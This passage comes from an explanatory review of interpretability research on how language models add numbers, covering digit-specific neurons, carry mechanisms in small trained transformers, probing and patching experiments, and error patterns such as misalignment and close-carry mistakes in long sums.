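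Levy and Geva suggest that storing a number as separate digits protects it from noise. If a model stored only the size of 120, an error of 1% could turn it into 121. An error of 1% in each digit would not change any of them.

### A set of neurons for each column

Storing digits separately would be most useful if the model also added them separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues searched Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B for neurons that depend on a single column of digits. They used three-digit sums in which no column reached 10, so each digit of the answer depended only on the two digits in its column.

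For the units column, they grouped 1,000 sums by their units digits. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all belong to the group for 7 and 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of sums in group c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation within that group, and μ is the neuron's mean activation over all the sums. A neuron has a high score if its activation differs a lot between groups but little within them. Such a neuron depends on the units digits and hardly at all on the rest of the problem. The researchers did the same for the tens and hundreds and kept the neurons that scored above a cut-off.

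In Llama 3 8B, this selected an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each relevant layer for at least one column. Nikankin and colleagues had needed only about 1.5% per layer to preserve most of the same model's arithmetic. Many of the neurons that Baeumel and colleagues selected probably respond to a digit but have little effect on the answer.

The researchers then swapped the activity of one column's neurons between two sums, as in the example where 578 became 573. The table shows how often a swap changed only the intended digit, across 200 pairs of sums that shared their first number.

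| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates come from the best of seven cut-offs for each set of neurons, so they are probably slightly too high. Many swaps also changed more than they should have. When the researchers swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points, but the probability of the intended answer rose by only 31. Another 11 points went to answers that also took their tens digit from the other sum, and about 30 went to answers with at least one digit from neither sum.

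Even so, random damage would rarely produce exactly the intended number. Swapping the hundreds neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the intended number's average probability from 0.23% to 45.79%. Du and colleagues also changed single digits in this model, using far fewer neurons, so more than one method supports some separate control of the digits.

Gemma 2 9B writes one digit per token, so it needs only the hundreds digit at first. Baeumel and colleagues found a large set of neurons for the hundreds, a set for the tens that mostly disappeared after four layers, and none for the units. They suggest that the tens neurons may help determine whether a carry will change the hundreds digit.

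### Swapping in a carry

Sums without carries cannot show whether the columns affect each other, so Baeumel and colleagues ran two more tests on Llama 3 8B, each with 200 swaps that should introduce a carry. In both examples below, the model is working on 347 + 231 = 578.

| Neurons swapped in | From | Answer if they also send the carry | Answer if they set only their own digit |
|---|---|---|---|
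| Units | 347 + 415 = 762 | 582 | 572 |
| Tens | 347 + 482 = 829 | 628 | 528 |

In both tests, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, much more than the answer with the carry. The researchers conclude that each set of neurons handles only its own column and that the model probably computes carries elsewhere.

The model must make up for the missing carry in some way. Two random units digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, so a model that ignored carries would get nearly half of all two-digit sums wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in these tests, answered 98% of such sums correctly.

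But the swaps don't show that there is a separate carry mechanism. If the model gets its tens digit from the approximate size of the two numbers, it needs no carry, and swapping the units neurons would still leave the tens digit unchanged. The researchers could also have missed carry neurons because they chose their neurons using sums without carries, which would have given a carry neuron nothing to signal. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, no earlier study had found an internal mechanism that both changes a digit and correctly updates the carry.

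The first test also fits poorly with the simplest version of the two-route account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If Llama combined an estimate near 578 with a last digit of 2, it should favour 582, the closest match, but it favoured 572. Some part of Llama seems to keep the tens digit at 7, not just the total near 578.

### Small models that learn to carry

The best evidence that a transformer can carry comes from small models trained only on arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez trained a one-layer model on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from the left, and three attention heads gather what it needs for each digit. For the thousands digit, they work like this:

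1. One head adds the two thousands digits and keeps the last digit of their sum.
2. Another head looks at the hundreds column and signals whether its digits total 10 or more, exactly 9, or less.
3. The remaining head looks at the tens column and signals whether its digits total 10 or more.
4. The MLP combines the three signals. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and each has one correct answer digit.

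When Quirke and Barez disabled the head that adds the column's own digits, the model's loss (a measure of its error) on simple digit additions rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Disabling either of the other two heads raised the loss only to 0.08. They did not directly test whether the MLP had memorized all 60 combinations.

This model can solve 45 + 55 = 100 but is unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000. The leading 1 in 1000 depends on the units digits, three columns to the right, but the heads attend only two columns to the right.

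Quirke, Clement Neo and Barez fixed this weakness in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They trained 46 models, most of them with two or three layers, and added many long chains of carries to the training data. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. These accurate models use an exact method that gives each column one of three values: 1 if it certainly sends a carry, 0 if it certainly does not, and U, for uncertain, if its digits total 9.

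Nothing enters the units column from the right, so a total of 9 there counts as 0. To combine a column with its neighbour on the right, the method keeps the left-hand value if it is 0 or 1 and takes the right-hand value if it is U. For 555 + 448, this gives:

1. The hundreds digits total 9, so the leading digit is uncertain (U).
2. The tens digits also total 9. Combining U with U leaves it uncertain.
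3. The units digits total 13, which gives a value of 1. Combining U with 1 gives 1, so the answer starts with 1.
4. For the hundreds digit, the tens and units combine to a carry of 1, and 9 + 1 gives 0.
5. For the tens digit, the units send a carry of 1, and 9 + 1 again gives 0.
6. The units digit is 3, so the answer is 1003.

The researchers found the parts this method requires in all 27 accurate models that could add, and tested four of those models more closely. When they changed only the carry that decided a digit, the models changed exactly the digits that depended on it. In a five-digit model, they also left 48 of 152 components working normally and fixed the rest at their average values. The model kept 94% of its addition accuracy, but kept none when the 48 components were chosen at random.

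The models follow these steps in a slightly different order. They determine early whether each column produces a carry on its own, but resolve chains of 9s only around the time they write the affected digit. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) reports that a different kind of model, which puts short codes into its output, produced codes that matched the same three column values.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a separate stage for adding the carry in two-layer models that output all three digits of a sum at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the MLP adds the 1. When Kruthoff switched off that MLP, the models got about 90% or more of the digits right where no carry was due. Where a carry was due, their answers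 were exactly 1 too low in 86–100% of cases. This pattern is hard to explain unless the MLP adds the carry.

However, models trained this way on three-digit sums solved only 10–15% of six-digit sums, whereas someone who knows the column method can add numbers of any length. Kruthoff acknowledges that "algorithm" is a loose term for what these models learned, although adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training data made them almost perfect at that length too. Kruthoff found signs of the same grouping by carry in two larger language models, Llemma 7B and Zephyr 7B, but did not test whether those models use it.

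### Giving the carry a place

Even a small model trained only on arithmetic may fail to learn carrying if the numbers are in an unhelpful format. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, 2026) trained models with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Carrying is harder in multiplication than in addition because each column adds up several products, and the carry can be as large as 30. With the numbers written normally, the model got 1% of the answers right. With a space between the digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

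A model predicts each digit from the position just before it. Without spaces, that position usually has to represent one digit while predicting the next. A space has no numerical value to represent, so its position may have room for the carry. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation against others, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow.

They found that the activations at each space in the answer lay roughly on a ring, with the angle corresponding to the carry into the next digit's column. To test whether the model used this carry information, they replaced the activations at one space with those from another multiplication that had a different carry but nearly always the same column total. If the carry falls from 10 to 5, for example, a digit of 7 should become 2. When they made the swap after the fifth of six layers, the thousands digit changed as predicted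 in 84% of cases.

Because the column totals matched, the space could contain the total with the carry added rather than the carry alone. Either way, the model must have accounted for the carry. The swap worked less well for some middle columns, where the carry first appeared at the neighbouring space to the left. Most of the model's remaining mistakes were off by 1 in a single digit, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

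Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between their findings and the bag of heuristics in general language models, because the training data for those models "never forced a systematic carry". Their own data did, because they included many examples with several carries. Quirke, Neo and Barez similarly devoted 60% of their training data to difficult cases. The longest chains of carries occur in only about three in 10,000 random ten-digit sums.

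General models learn mostly from ordinary text, which contains few long sums, so they can predict nearly all of it without resolving a long chain of carries. This could explain why they might not learn to carry, but it does not prove that they haven't. Arithmetic is also a larger part of some models' training than others'. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) reports that a small model trained on written working later retrieved some intermediate results directly, without the steps it had been taught to write out.

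The transformer architecture can support digit-by-digit addition. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, runs a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The first entries, from the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, had 1,644 and 6,080 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent later designed one with five parameters that passed all 10,010 tests. The model's carry depends on the digits it has already written. Because the agent worked out this design from the contest rules, the result shows that a transformer can add this way but not that training will produce one that does.

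Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* that a model can add numbers far longer than any it has practised on if it learns two rules, one for adding two digits and one for when to carry. The column method reduces the addition of any two numbers to these rules. They report that even simple networks can add such long numbers with the right input format and carry rule, and that some carry rules are much easier to learn than others.

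### Columns in parallel

Even the small models that carry digits process many columns in parallel, rather than working from right to left as children learn to do at school. They can sometimes write the first digit without using the units. In 364 + 823, the hundreds digits total 11, so the answer must start with 1 whatever the other digits are. Designers of computer chips use a similar shortcut, called carry lookahead, to avoid waiting for carries to pass through every column.

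*Shattered Compositionality* also offers an explanation of why its small models, which added four numbers, learned the leftmost digit of the total first. A large leading digit in one number makes a large leading digit in the total more likely, but the units digit of one number gives no clue to the total's units digit unless the model also takes into account the units digits of the other three.

Once a model can determine whether a column carries, the digit in that column becomes easier to predict. For example, if one of two numbers being added has a tens digit of 7 and the tens column does not carry, the tens digit of the answer must be 7, 8 or 9. The researchers tested whether the lower digits depended on the higher ones in this way by replacing the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models failed to learn the hundreds, tens or units, although the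 column method does not need the thousands digit to find them.

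## Do the four accounts conflict, and is there a carry inside?

Evidence for all four accounts comes at least partly from Llama 3 8B or the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Two such similar models are unlikely to add small numbers in four unrelated ways. Some of the accounts may be wrong about these models, or the accounts may describe the same process in different terms.

### What each account predicts

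| Account | Parts that matter | Effect of altering them | Where long numbers should cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many heuristics | A few hundred neurons per layer, each with its own pattern | Errors on problems that fit the pattern | Totals that few rules cover |
| Rough total and last digit | Two separate routes | Wrong size with the right last digit, or the reverse | Any digit except the last |
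| Circles | Groups of neurons, one for each period | Confusion between numbers a full turn apart | Totals beyond the longest circle, or spread over several tokens |
| Separate digits | One set of neurons for each column | A change in one digit | Columns that receive a carry |

A single wrong answer is rarely enough to tell the accounts apart. A model that gives 85 for 36 + 59 might have a weak rule for the tens digit, a low estimate of the sum, too small an angle on the circle with a period of 100, or a missing carry.

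Long numbers should distinguish the accounts better. A model that combines an estimate with an exact last digit needs an estimate within 4 of the total, however long the total is. A model that uses circles avoids this problem if it has enough of them, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Once it has computed the last two digits, only ten positions on the circle of 1,000 are still possible, and they are 36° apart. The angle can be off by almost 18° and still give the right hundreds digit, and the same margin applies to every circle with a longer period. The circles don't need to pass carries to each other, because each one adds whole numbers rather than single digits. A model that adds each column separately does need a carry whenever a column reaches 10.

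### One mechanism at several levels?

A neuron that detects totals ending in 5 could get its input from the circle with a period of 10. Suppose the input is the cosine of the angle between the total's position on that circle and the position of 5. The input is 1 for a total ending in 5, 0.81 for one ending in 4 or 6, and 0.31 for one ending in 3 or 7. If the neuron becomes active only above 0.9, it responds only to totals ending in 5. Researchers could then describe the same mechanism as a rule or a circle, depending on whether they looked at the neuron or its input.

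Neurons that each follow a rule can also represent a circle together. Feucht and colleagues found an example among their 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. In questions about hours, one neuron in the period-5 group multiplies two signals. One responds to starting times that are multiples of 5, and the other to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. By itself, this is a narrow rule about the inputs, much like those in the bag of heuristics, but the group's combined output points to the correct angle on the circle.

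This is the best evidence that heuristics and circles are compatible, but it comes from one layer of one model. The two signals were also easiest to separate in the calendar questions. On plain sums, both signals in all 28 neurons depended on both numbers.

The proposal explains the size of the total less well. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can't get this range from a circle of 100 alone, because 50 to 80 and 250 to 280 fall on the same part of the circle. It also needs a longer circle or a direct measure of size, such as the straight line in the helix. When Feucht and colleagues switched off everything in layer 18's MLP except the 28 neurons, accuracy on plain sums fell only from 95% to 86%. Most of the new errors came when both numbers were large, as one would expect if the set lacked neurons with longer periods.

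One neuron can also fit both a size rule and a digit rule. Nikankin and colleagues list a neuron in layer 30 that most strongly favours the tokens 5, 05 and 005. Their program labelled it as both a digit rule (the result is 005) and a range rule (the result is between 4 and 6), but the neuron may simply help the model write the number five.

The account in which the model handles each digit separately is harder to reconcile with the others. A neuron with a period of 20 treats 15 and 35 alike but distinguishes both from 25, so its activity depends on both the units digit and whether the tens digit is odd or even. The neurons with periods of 20 and 50 are therefore evidence against a purely digit-by-digit method in Llama 3.1 8B. However, in the carry test by Baeumel and colleagues, Llama 3 8B favoured 572 over 582, which is as hard to explain with the circle account as with the two-route account.

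### Why the neuron counts differ

If the accounts describe one mechanism, it is puzzling that they involve such different numbers of neurons.

| Study | Neurons selected | What the selection required |
|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | 28 in layer 18 (0.2%) | Output aimed at the part of the activations that represents the total |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 200 per layer (about 1.5%) | A large effect on the answer |
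| Baeumel and colleagues | 60.3% per relevant layer | Activity that depends on the digits in one column |

The first two studies looked for neurons that affect the calculation, and the third for neurons that respond to particular digits.

A neuron can also appear to respond to a digit when it tracks the result's position on a circle. Suppose a neuron's activity is a smooth wave with a period of 100, and the results are spread evenly from 0 to 99. The activity changes little between 30 and 39, so the tens digit accounts for about 97% of its variation. That gives a Fisher score of about 30, which would make it look like a tens-digit neuron even though it never separates the tens from the units. A high score therefore can't show which of the two accounts is right.

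The swaps between sums are better evidence for separate digits, but each set of neurons was too large to show how many neurons control a digit. Du and colleagues changed the units digit with only 100 neurons, so most of the 60% are probably unnecessary for that.

### Different problems, different circuits

The studies also used different problems. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99, and Baeumel and colleagues chose their neurons using three-digit sums without carries. A model might not solve all these problems in the same way.

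Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how much a circuit depends on the problems used to find it. They mixed addition with an unrelated task, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the circuit found from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means it matches the full model. The circuit found from addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the boxes. All but 2% of the mixed circuit's connections were also in the circuit found from addition alone or the one found from the boxes alone. High faithfulness, such as the 96% that Nikankin and colleagues reported, therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

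Rai and colleagues then varied the problems within each task and checked whether a circuit found on one version also worked on another. Across four tasks and three models, circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs of versions. Addition did better than most, with three of its five pairs transferring in both directions and the other two in one direction. All five pairs were in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one of the one-way pairs, a circuit found mainly from sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't handle three.

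This suggests that Llama uses many of the same parts for different kinds of short sum, which makes it less likely that the four accounts disagree only because of their choice of problems. But every number and total fitted into a single token, so the test didn't cover long sums. A circuit is also only a list of connected parts, which could carry out different steps on different problems.

### Symbols, shortcuts and understanding

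All four accounts assume that the model in some way represents numbers or their digits as quantities. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, that models learn shortcuts from input symbols to output symbols. For example, the last digits of 27 and 38 are enough to show that their product ends in 6. In their view, a model first learns the shortcuts that need the fewest digits and learns more complicated ones only when it has to.

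Most of their evidence comes from multiplication. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on products of numbers with three to five digits and measured accuracy at each position of the answer. The first and last digits were right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy in the middle fell to around 10%. They also showed that a few input digits are often enough to predict the two ends of a product, but not the middle. But a person using the column method would probably also make most mistakes in the middle, where there are more partial products to add and more carries.

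Deng and colleagues also trained the models on altered versions of two-digit addition. Adding an extra 1, 15 or 115 to every answer changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. When the models had to give only the last digit of the sum, accuracy rose by 26.1 points in Gemma and 13.7 in Llama. They conclude that difficulty depends on how varied the possible answers are, and that a model learns a false rule as easily as a true one if the variety is the same. But these results don't show whether the models match symbols or calculate, because a model that really adds could also learn to include a constant, and one digit should be easier to produce than the whole sum by any method.

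It is also unclear where shortcuts end and an algorithm begins. In a random sum of two three-digit numbers, a model that adds only the hundreds digits and ignores carries gets the answer's hundreds digit right 50.5% of the time. Using the tens digits as well raises this to 95.5%, and using the units digits too raises it to 100%. A model whose shortcuts used more and more of the digits would eventually account for every carry, whether or not it represented any of them separately.

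Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the same kind of evidence to argue that models can understand some things. They define "principled understanding" as replacing many memorized facts with a compact circuit for the rule that connects them. Their main example is the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained, which first memorized modular sums and later computed them using rotations around circles.

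They are more cautious about ordinary addition. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some general and some shallow. They say people also use shortcuts but can override them and look for a simpler explanation. A correct answer from a model doesn't show which kind of mechanism produced it. But if the heuristics in Llama 3.1 8B are parts of a few circles, its addition is closer to their example of principled understanding than this description suggests.

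Beckmann and Queloz also compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for the last one or two digits with the way people carry. The comparison is loose, because a model that computes 95 directly from 36 + 59 does not have to carry the 1 from 6 + 9.

### Carries that a probe can read

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for carries in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which solved 97% of sums with up to six digits. Yan trained a separate probe for each of the model's 32 layers, using the activations just before the model began its answer. The probes for carries in three-digit sums improved from around layer 14, and those for the total improved sharply around layer 16. Both were almost perfect by layer 19. Probes for the separate digits of the answer became reliable only after about layer 28.

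Yan also converted the activations at each layer directly into scores for the possible next tokens. The correct total first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. In Yan's interpretation, the model recognizes the form of the problem, calculates carries and the total, separates the digits, and finally prepares the output. Yan sees this as similar to how people work through a sum step by step.

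The order doesn't match the column method, in which a person finds each carry before the next digit and has the total only at the end. The apparent delay between the total and its digits may also come from how Yan set up the probes. Each group of totals covered ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, so a probe could identify the total from its last digit alone. That probe learned from 400 examples of each total, while the digit probes had only 1,000 problems in all, with totals across the three-digit range. The digit probes may have become accurate later because their task was harder, not because the model separated the digits later.

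A probe can also read a carry that the model did not calculate. If the activations contain both units digits, even a simple probe can learn to add them and check whether the sum reaches 10. The timing fits this explanation. When Feucht and colleagues gave calendar questions to the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, both inputs were present at the final position shortly before layer 18. Yan's probes may have become accurate when both numbers reached that position.

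Yan acknowledges that the probes can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. Researchers have to patch the supposed carry to find out.

### Swapping the carry

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included such a test in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of interpreting models. In one example, the model is adding 17 and 25, a sum with a carry from the units to the tens. The researchers replace the part of the activations that supposedly represents the carry with the same part from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If that part does represent the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

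They tried five ways of finding the right part of the activations and scored each by how often the model gave the predicted answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the best score at any layer was 44%, and they judged the results no better than chance. Llama 3.1 8B reached 65%, which they called only "faint signs of success".

Even the 65% may have little to do with carries. Half of the test used random pairs of sums, and the other half used pairs that differed in the carry but had the same tens digits in the numbers being added. In the second half, the carry also determines the tens digit of the answer, so replacing either one has the same effect.

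| Original sum | Sum supplying the activations | Answer if they represent the carry | Answer if they represent the answer's tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

Only pairs like the second distinguish the two. When Mueller and colleagues tested Llama on random pairs alone, the method failed completely. They concluded that the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer.

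Llama may still calculate a carry. The researchers looked for it at only two positions in the text and mostly assumed it would lie along fixed directions in the activations, but they suggest the model might represent it in a more complicated way. A single MLP layer might also compute the tens digit directly from the digits of both numbers, accounting for the carry without passing it to later layers. Attempts in 2026 to flip a carry inside Olmo 3 failed as well, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* cautions that such failures don't show that the information is absent.

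But researchers can find a carry this way in some networks, as Quirke, Neo and Barez did in small models trained on arithmetic.

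## What errors in long sums show about the method

Researchers need access to a model's internals to patch it, but not to study its wrong answers, which are common in long sums. Long sums also make carries harder to avoid, because a number with dozens of digits takes up several tokens, and a carry from the digits on the right can change the ones on the left.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published a test of long addition. It covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they asked 100 sums of two random numbers of that length. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the right total.

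Every model became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made some mistakes at 20 digits. This decline is weak evidence of how the models add, because if every column has a small chance of going wrong, longer sums will contain more errors whatever the method. People also make more mistakes on longer sums. The wrong answers are more informative, and Bie and colleagues found that most of them were of two kinds.

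### Misaligned numbers

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011, but if the first number moves one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

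The size of the shift usually matched the model's token length. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which give each digit its own token, most often shifted it by one. These models seem to have found the wrong token in one of the numbers and then added correctly. That suggests they add long numbers piece by piece, since a rough estimate of the total would not give six exact digits of a shifted sum.

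GPT-5's accuracy was also significantly higher when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. A 21-digit number fills seven tokens exactly, but a 20-digit number fills six and leaves two digits in a shorter token. Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit pattern, but those in the single-digit models did not. A person adding in columns would have no reason to find 21 digits easier than 20. Still, the single-digit models tended to misalign numbers more often overall, so grouping digits may help as long as the groups are equal.

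### Close carry errors

The other common mistake occurs at close carries, the columns that total 9 or 10 once any incoming carry is added. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column totals 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, just enough to send a carry to the hundreds. A model that starts its answer with 3 has missed that carry. In 256 + 142 = 398, the tens column totals 9, and a model that starts with 4 has added a carry that should not be there. Bie and colleagues classified each answer by its leftmost wrong digit.

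Misalignment and close carry errors together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, and the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. A randomly chosen wrong digit would count as a close carry error only about 2% of the time, so the definition is fairly narrow.

Close carry errors look like slips in the column method, but they differ from the most familiar one, forgetting to carry. Someone who adds 36 and 59 and forgets the carry writes 85, which is not a close carry error because 6 + 9 is 15, not 9 or 10. A person who forgets carries should forget them about as often when a column totals 15 as when it totals 10, and should not add extra ones when it totals 9. The models got digits next to a column totaling 9 or 10 wrong far more often than they made other carry mistakes.

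Miscounting a column by one doesn't explain the pattern well either. It could turn a total of 10 into 9 and lose a carry, but only about a fifth of columns total 9 or 10. In most of the others, the same error would only make that column's own digit wrong.

A poor estimate of the sum of the digits to the right would explain it better. In 147 + 255, the last two digits of each number give 47 + 55 = 102. A model that estimates this as 98 will miss the carry into the hundreds. In 36 + 59, the last digits add up to 15, so the model would miss the carry only if it estimated that sum as less than 10.

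*The Shape of Addition* turns this idea into a formula and tests it in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, it defines a "carry potential":

Φ = r_1/10 + r_2/100 + r_3/1000 + …

Here r_1 is the total of the digits one column to the right, r_2 is the total of the digits two columns to the right, and so on, before any carrying. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry, 1. The researchers propose that the model has only a noisy estimate of Φ, so it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. They found this pattern in its errors.

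They also found that Qwen's activations in the last layer changed gradually with Φ, even among sums with the same carry. A model that had already computed each carry as 0, 1 or 2 would not need to keep this information. This fits the errors well, but doesn't prove that the model gets its carries by rounding Φ.

Multiplication errors can follow a different pattern. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the error was even 92.7% of the time, versus 44.4% expected by chance. A carry that is off by 1 would give an odd error. The model seems to have determined whether the digit was odd or even without determining its size.

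### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *The Lookahead Limitation*. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to predict each carry, and they think it does so by looking only at the two digits in the next column to the right. Those digits determine the carry unless they total 9, in which case the model guesses.

The following table shows the chance that this rule, a noisy estimate, and a method that forgets carries would each get the hundreds digit wrong. The last two use invented numbers. The noisy estimate of what comes from the right has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, and the forgetful method drops one carry in ten.

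| Sum | Total from the last two digits | Forgotten carries | One-column lookahead | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 140 | 10% | 0% | Almost 0% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 115 | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 102 | 19% | 50% | 34% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 98 | 0% | 50% | 34% |
| 250 + 141 = 391 | 91 | 0% | 50% | 4% |

Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that write one digit per token, on several kinds of sums, with 100 sums of each kind. When the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, both models got the hundreds digit right 99–100% of the time. When the tens digits added up to 9 and there was a carry from the units, as in 246 + 155 = 401, Mistral got the hundreds digit right 77% of the time and Gemma 81%. When the tens digits added up to 9 and there was no carry from the units, Mistral got it right 71% of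 the time and Gemma 86%.

These results count against simple forgetting, since the models almost never missed an obvious carry and often added one that wasn't there. But both models did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have used some information from the units column, as a noisy estimate would and a strict one-column rule would not.

An incorrect assumption weakens another of their arguments. They calculate that the rule should give the right first digit in 97.4% of ordinary three-digit sums, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma when the prompt contained no example. But their calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the rule should be right in about 95% of sums, which is lower than Gemma's measured accuracy.

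The rule also explains only some of the errors in sums of more than two numbers. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and looking one column ahead leaves it uncertain more often than with two. Gemma solved 96.5% of sums of two numbers but only 37.6% of sums of four. But it also got the units digit wrong in about 42% of the sums of four, which the rule can't explain because nothing carries into the units column.

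Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got nearly all the hard three-digit sums right. Baeumel and colleagues then used six-digit numbers, so that a carry had to cross from one token to another. Llama did well on sums such as 111,721 + 111,435, where the last three digits total 1,156. On sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where they total 1,016, it was much less accurate on the last digit of the answer's first token. This would happen if the model looked only one digit past the token boundary, because 3 + 6 = 9 leaves the carry uncertain. It would also happen if the model estimated the total too roughly to reliably distinguish 1,016 from 999.

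Llama can account for a carry between tokens if the right-hand groups add up to clearly more than 1,000. The patching experiments that failed to find a carry in Llama 3.1 8B did not test this, because they used sums that fit into a single token. In the published version of their study, Baeumel and colleagues report the same limited lookahead in models of different sizes.

### Random slips and children's bugs

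Children make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called the systematic ones "bugs" in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978). One of their examples is a pupil who gave these answers:

- 328 + 917 = 1345
- 989 + 52 = 1141
- 66 + 887 = 1053

Each total is 100 too high. The pupil carried correctly from the units to the tens but did not reset the carry to zero afterwards. In 328 + 917, the pupil added the 1 from 8 + 7 to the tens and then to the hundreds as well. A child who counts carries on their fingers and forgets to put the fingers down would make this mistake. Someone who has spotted the bug can predict the pupil's next wrong answer.

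Most research on such bugs concerns subtraction. A common one is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that 52 − 17 gives 45. Brown and Kurt VanLehn later suggested, in *Repair Theory* (1980), that children invent these procedures when they reach a step they don't know how to do. They also noted that a child may replace one bug with another.

The models' close carry errors look more like random slips. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple process in which a model makes an error at each close carry with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. If a sum has n close carries, the chance of getting them all right is

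(1 − p)^n

A sum of about 75 digits contains about 15 close carries. If a model has an independent 2% chance of getting each one wrong, it has about a 74% chance (0.98^15) of getting all 15 right.

Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They chose p for each model to match its overall error rate, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the first mistake is most likely at the first close carry and becomes steadily less likely at each later one. Gemma 3 27B fitted this prediction well. Several other models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last close carry, where fewer digits remain to the right.

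A bug like the pupil's would instead cause an error every time a sum met certain conditions, and none otherwise. Independent errors could still repeat when the model is given the same sum again, because they might depend on the exact digits around each close carry, which vary unpredictably from one random sum to the next. Asking each model the same sums many times would help to show whether its errors depend on the digits in this way or vary randomly between attempts.

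The misalignment errors are more systematic in that they become more common at particular lengths. But a model that misaligns some 20-digit numbers gets others right, whereas Brown and Burton's pupil made the same mistake whenever the conditions for it arose.

### Sums written in letters

Another test for a general method is to change the symbols. The column method works with any ten symbols if the person using it knows what each pair adds up to. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 36 + 59 = 95 becomes ie + vc = cv.

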